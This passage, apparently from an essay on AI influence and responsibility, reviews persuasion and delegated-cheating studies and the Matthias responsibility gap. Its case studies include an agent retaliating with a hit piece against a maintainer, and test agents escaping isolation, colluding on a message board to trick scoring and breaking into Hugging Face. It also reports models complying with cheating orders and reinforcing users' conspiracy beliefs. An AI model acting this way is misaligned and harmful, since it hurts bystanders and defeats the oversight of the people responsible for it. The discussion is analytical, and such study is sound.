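| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

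The AI models lost their lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held them to roughly a debater's speed and length. Without that limit, a model sent about 294 words within a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Claims were linked to persuasion whether or not they were true, and participants were very bad at noticing which persuaders made things up.

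This seems to conflict with the finding of Landes and colleagues that good reasons add nothing to a recommendation. But Landes's participants read four sentences about a familiar kind of choice, whereas these participants spent a median of 14 minutes hearing facts about policy that many of them wouldn't have known. The two findings may have the same cause. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people might treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Someone who does that is responding to the number of arguments and may not be weighing their content.

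The last experiment measured a real choice about a small sum of money. Its 2,888 participants either discussed Save the Children with a persuader or, in a control group, chatted about something unrelated. They then decided how much of their own £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, participants whom Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to persuade gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

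All of this took place in text, between strangers who were paid to take part. A canvasser might be more persuasive in person, and a friend might be more persuasive still. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which stopped people from using AI-written text but may have slowed the human persuaders down.

### Handing over the task

An AI system can also change people's behaviour by acting on their behalf. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

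They used a simple game. A participant rolls a die ten times, sees each result in private and reports it. Each report earns as many cents as the number reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earns an extra four cents. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine that would report for them. The machines weren't language models, and the participants gave their instructions in one of three ways:

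- Some wrote explicit rules, stating what the machine should report for each possible roll.
- Some chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from. The reports in the examples were honest, sometimes inflated or always 6.
- Some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest. Among people who delegated the reporting, the share fell to about 75% with explicit rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. In a second experiment, where delegating was optional, the figures for those who delegated were very similar. The researchers had to define honesty differently for each kind of instruction, but the main results also held when they compared the numbers reported.

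They attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. Turning a dial towards profit lets someone leave the machine to work out how to get it, without having to spell out a lie such as "if I roll a 1, report a 6". Similarly, a warehouse manager might be ashamed to tell an AI agent to forge safety records but quite comfortable telling it that there must be no overdue tests, which could lead the agent to forge a record without being asked.

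People usually instruct language models in ordinary sentences, so in another experiment 390 people wrote instructions that way for both a human agent and a machine. They requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly the same share as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

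When people asked for as much cheating as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though they lost money by doing so. They did this even when they received instructions written for a machine.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the instructions, and a general reminder about fairness and integrity helped somewhat. The most effective warning told the model that it was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. Such a specific ban works only if someone has foreseen that kind of cheating, and nobody can write one for every form of dishonesty. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models. People may also behave differently when they stand to gain more than a few cents or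 when somebody could be hurt.

### Ordinary conversations

Experiments can show that a model's reply affects people, but not how often harmful influence occurs in everyday use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, when the paper came out.

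The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so they mostly counted conversations with the potential for disempowerment. They used Claude models to sort the conversations by severity, which let them avoid reading users' messages. On a test set, more than 95% of the main model's ratings came within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

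Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could badly distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Conversations that could badly distort a user's value judgements or actions were rarer, though each kind made up more than one in 10,000. The researchers calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the most common kind.

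Rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to people who ask for personal advice.

Some transcripts showed that harm had probably occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, for example because they had acted on a conspiracy theory. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no signs of harm involving value judgements. They think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking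 advice may never return to say so.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential, which agrees with the finding that people prefer models that take their side. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but one possibility is that the kind of user who leaves feedback changed.

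These rates don't measure how much Claude influences people, because the study had no comparison group. Some of the users who sent a message they regretted might have written something worse without help. A conversation like Ruth's would probably count as mild, because she asked for one piece of advice and made the decision herself. The study's categories cover users who betray their own values or misunderstand their situation, but not bystanders who get hurt.

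### Opinions, choices and lasting change

Most of the larger effects are on what people said. Participants moved a slider, rated a policy or reported how willing they were to apologise, without committing to anything. The donations and the die rolls show that models can also affect choices with money at stake, though only pennies. We can't work out the size of one kind of effect from the other. For example, a 13-point shift in what people think someone should do about a laptop doesn't mean that 13% of people would sell theirs differently.

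There is better evidence about how long the effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated the policies again, most about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

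Other effects have lasted longer. Landes and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. Two months later, the reduction had not changed significantly. This is also the clearest case here of a model improving people's judgement, since it weakened a false belief. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work by Costello and others in which models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

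Whether it matters that persuasion fades depends on the decision. If an opinion about housing policy returns to normal before an election, the change may have no consequences. But Ruth needed to be persuaded for only four days. Someone who sends a resignation letter or cuts off a brother can't undo it just because the argument no longer persuades them.

The fading of these effects may also matter less if people keep consulting an assistant. Almost all of these experiments tested a single session, while many people use an assistant every day. Repeated conversations might renew or strengthen an effect, or users might learn to discount what they read. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question still to be tested.

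### Why these results don't test moral agency

Changing people's decisions does not show that a language model is a moral agent. In the experiments on moral advice, the passages that changed people's answers were stored text. GPT-4o had written 12 of them in advance, and the researchers showed the same ones repeatedly, even when participants believed that AdviceAI was writing to them at that moment. A printed card could have had the same effect without being a moral agent.

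In the comparisons between human and AI labels, the supposed source of a reply made no detectable difference to its influence. People may not care who is advising them, or they may respond to a chatbot as they would to a person. Freire and colleagues note that people may do the latter even when they know they are talking to a computer. Both explanations are about readers, so these comparisons also don't help us learn anything about what wrote the reply.

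The cheating experiments bear more directly on whether models are moral agents, because they measured what models did. Human agents often refused dishonest orders and models seldom did. This difference doesn't show that only the humans had a conscience, because moral agents also obey bad orders, as the humans who reported false rolls did. Refusing isn't strong evidence of moral agency either. GPT-4 stopped cheating most of the time when the researchers added a single sentence to its instructions, and that sentence is unlikely to have turned it into a moral agent.

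Some of Claude's users addressed it as "Master" or asked its permission for everyday decisions. This shows how much authority they gave it, which helps predict whether they will follow its advice. But it is poor evidence of what Claude is, because people can attribute intentions even to simple shapes. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which people who watched a short film of moving triangles and circles described a chase, a fight and an escape.

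## Who is responsible when the system is not a moral agent

The cleaner with the damaged lungs will want to know who is to blame. Martin forged the record and Ruth waited, so both are partly to blame. The system's advice to wait also contributed, but the system may not be the kind of thing that can be blamed. The engineers who built it never saw Ruth's question and couldn't have predicted the model's answer, so perhaps nobody is to blame for the advice's part in the harm.

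### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn will often leave no one who can fairly be held responsible for what they do. He starts with how we treat an ordinary product such as a candle. If it burns down a house in normal use, we hold the owner responsible, but if it explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. The user learns what to expect from an operating manual (an unwritten one, for candles), and this passes control, and responsibility with it, from the maker to her. For Matthias, a person has control only if she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can choose freely between alternatives in the light of them.

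One of Matthias's examples of a learning machine is a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting to the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. Nobody instructed the lift to do this, and the manufacturer can say that it had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay. In another example, a robot dog learns to gallop to save battery power and runs into a small child. If it makes no sense to blame the lift or the robot, there seems to be nobody left to blame. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame people for what they couldn't control, and unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines. He concludes that morality and the law must find a new way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

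The argument assumes that blame requires control and foresight, which is true only in a loose sense. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control over the car when it hits a cyclist, and doesn't know the cyclist is there. We still blame him, because he chose to drive when he could tell he was tired. People can be to blame for harm they didn't foresee if they could have foreseen that kind of harm in time to prevent it.

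This makes it harder to claim that the makers and users of learning machines lack the control that blame requires. Matthias's best examples keep learning after the sale. A language model usually doesn't, so its developers can test the same network that will answer Ruth. They can't test every question, and Matthias says that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But we blame people for taking risks without requiring that they knew who would get hurt. Suppose tests show that one in 10,000 replies about workplace hazards is dangerous, and 100,000 people ask such questions. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one person gets a dangerous reply is

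$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.99995$$

The developers couldn't have named Ruth, but they could have been almost certain that there would be someone like her.

The argument also assumes that we can't blame the assistant, which philosophers still dispute. But even if the assistant did deserve blame, its developers might deserve some too, just as a manager who knowingly sends out a reckless employee shares the blame for what the employee does.

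### Replies to Matthias

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it is the best reply to his argument. Someone who knows she can't predict a machine has a reason not to use it where it could hurt people. A keeper who walks a tiger through a market can't predict whom it will bite, and that is a reason to blame her for taking it there.

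Matthias could answer that sometimes there is no safer choice. He describes a program that looks for lung cancer in places where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. Suppose the clinic knows this and warns its patients, and the program wrongly reports that a healthy woman has cancer. Plausibly, nobody is to blame for her ordeal. But the same is true when a careful surgeon's patient suffers a rare complication, and we don't need a new theory of responsibility for surgery. So there can be harm without blame, but only where everybody has taken proper care. Ruth's case isn't clearly like that, since the developers could have trained the assistant to ask who works near a hazard before it recommends delay.

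Another reply is that there is no gap. Keshet says that because language models can't be responsible, responsibility remains with their designers, deployers, users and institutions. That needs a further argument, because an earthquake can't be responsible either, and the damage it does isn't automatically somebody's fault. One such argument is that a machine has no right to act on its own, so whoever sets it to work lends it her own right to act and accepts responsibility in advance for what it does. This argument fits a company that puts a chatbot on its website. But the company accepts a duty to explain, apologise and pay, which it could have without having done anything wrong, so the argument doesn't establish whether anyone deserves blame for the harm.

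Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign because too many people are candidates for it. *Responsibility gaps, LLMs & organisations* (Constantinescu and Kaptein, 2025) approaches responsibility for language models in terms of many agents, levels and interactions. In Ruth's case, some raters preferred gentle replies, a manager approved the tests, and the warehouse may have given its staff no guidance about using assistants. Each can blame the others. But sharing blame doesn't necessarily reduce it. If three people push a car over a cliff together, each is fully to blame. People who don't know what the others are doing have a better excuse, and such ignorance is common in large organisations.

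The law can also compensate the cleaner without deciding whether anyone did wrong. Under strict liability, someone who keeps a dangerous animal or sells a defective product may have to pay for the harm it does even if she took reasonable care. Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as other ways to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Such rules would cover the cleaner's medical bills, and strict liability would also give developers a reason to make their systems safer.

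### An agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The change addressed an issue labelled as a good first task (Willison, 2026). The account appeared to belong to MJ Rathbun, an AI agent built with the OpenClaw platform. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code. A post then appeared on the agent's blog, accusing him of prejudice and, as 404 Media reports, of "gatekeeping".

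The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account, quotes a statement from the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. He had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and blog about its work. He said he hadn't ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent told him about other people's comments, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the post drew complaints, he told the agent to act more professionally, but he left it running for six days.

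A text file described the agent's character as that of a "scientific programming God". It contained instructions not to stand down when right and not to be offensive or leak private information, with everything else fair game. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had been added. The agent therefore resembles Matthias's lift more than an ordinary assistant does, because its instructions could change while it was working.

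Nobody has verified the operator's story. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. An earlier instalment of The Shamblog shows that the post came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which suggests that software was running the account, though somebody could still have told the software to retaliate.

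If the operator ordered the attack, he is plainly to blame. If he didn't, he still gave the agent public accounts and a combative character, and discouraged it from consulting him, though he could have read its posts before they went out. Even if he couldn't have predicted this post about this man, he could have predicted that an agent told not to back down would quarrel with somebody, so his position is like the tired driver's. OpenClaw's developers also contributed by inviting the agent, in their standard version of the file, to edit it. The companies that supplied the models were less able to prevent the attack, because the operator switched between several companies' models and none of the companies could see everything the agent did.

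The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who thought the apology half-hearted. Because the operator stayed anonymous, he could apologise without facing any consequences under his own name. The news site Ars Technica had published an article about the affair containing quotations that an AI system had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article and admitted the error, and its reporter apologised. In both cases somebody had let software publish falsehoods about Shambaugh, but readers knew whom to hold to account only in the case of Ars Technica.

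The agent's account later posted a comment disputing that the operator was responsible, on the grounds that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, whereas an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. But an operator can also switch an agent off. Shambaugh asked this operator to do so, and the account became inactive.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. AI agents built on those models escaped the computers meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no human directed these actions and that attempts to cheat on the tests were a main cause.

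Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to find out how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring.

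OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. One of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or its significance. OpenAI also has software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

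The tests made cheating more likely. The main test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Earlier training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. OpenAI now rewards them for stopping when a task is impossible.

Someone can be to blame even if nobody foresaw an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Agents had already reached the internet without permission, so more incidents of that kind were foreseeable. It is harder to pick out one person who should have stopped the tests. The team that saw the warning signs in May may not have known about the later tests, and the leaders in July didn't know what the team had seen. The company's staff had not put this information together, and the company decides who has to tell whom. This is one reason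 to hold the company responsible as well as the individuals in it.

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's mistakes comes from OpenAI. METR took no payment, but it had agreed to study only how the agents behaved, not the safeguards or the company's response. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would require access to the models and their training data, as well as interviews with staff.

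OpenAI answered for the incident as a company. It disclosed its part on 21 July, published a technical report in August, and said the incident should never have happened. It also paused some training and is writing clearer rules about who can stop a test. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. Such rules make it easier to say afterwards who should have acted.

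### Courts and laws

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for incorrect information from its chatbot. In 2022, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. This contradicted the airline's policy page, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

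The tribunal decided the case without a theory of the chatbot's mind or an explanation of how it worked, which Air Canada hadn't given. But this was a small claim, and the decision doesn't bind other courts. The airline had also published the correct answer to Moffatt's question, while the developer's website doesn't cover what Ruth should do about Martin. Moffatt had relied on the chatbot himself, but the cleaner never spoke to the assistant and would need a different legal argument.

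A California law in force since January 2026 rules out a similar defence. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the law as barring anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". On that wording, the law does not make anyone automatically liable, and a person who sues still has to show that the defendant broke some other rule.

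Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, relied on this law when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants a court order against further unauthorised access and doesn't seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

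The California hacking law that LASST cites applies to people who *knowingly* access computers without permission, so the claim depends partly on who knew what. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents knew they had no permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. If the court doubts that software can know anything in the legal sense, the case may depend on what the employees knew, which would make the warnings from May and June very important.

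The State of California has since sued OpenAI as well, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a summary of an NBC News report in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. The state accuses the company of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its safety measures. It alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 of them public.

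Liability without fault is also in dispute. Survivors and victims' families from a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in October to dismiss three such suits, arguing in part that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective one. If courts accept this, people harmed by a chatbot's replies may be unable to use product-defect rules and may have to prove negligence instead. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still seeking dismissal of amended versions of the suits in late November.

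### Agents, tools and excuses

Calling a system an agent can help people avoid blame. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, calls this "responsibility laundering" and warns that giving AI systems legal personhood would make it easier. Rathbun's operator used similar language when he wrote that he didn't know why the agent "decided" to post the attack. In the delegation experiments, people cheated more when a machine did the reporting, which suggests that some people welcome this distance from actions they initiated.

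The essay proposes that every AI agent acting in public should have a named person who authorises what it may do, can stop it at any time, and answers for it even when it exceeds its permissions. Shambaugh would then have known on the first day whom to contact. The essay says this person must have real authority, because the arrangement would fail if companies gave the role to junior staff who couldn't stop the agent. Even then, a person who had set sensible limits and supervised the agent well might have to answer for harm that wasn't her fault.

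The opposite view is that these systems are just tools. A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) wrote that AI can no more take responsibility for the attack on Shambaugh than a typewriter can, and that any blame belongs to the human behind it. That may be right about blame, but the comparison is misleading about the risk, because an AI agent can research its critics while its owner is asleep. Anyone who thinks of an agent as a typewriter will look for the person who ordered the harm, and may conclude that nobody is to blame if nobody ordered it. In the Hugging Face case, and probably in Shambaugh's, the main fault was poor supervision.

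The Hugging Face agents show why typewriters are a poor model for supervising AI agents. One of them wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as permission and continued. To guard against this, OpenAI has to consider what its agents are trying to achieve and whose instructions they will accept, even if it would be wrong to blame them. Similarly, the owner of a guard dog considers what the dog might do when she decides how high to build her fence, and she is responsible if it gets out and bites a neighbour.
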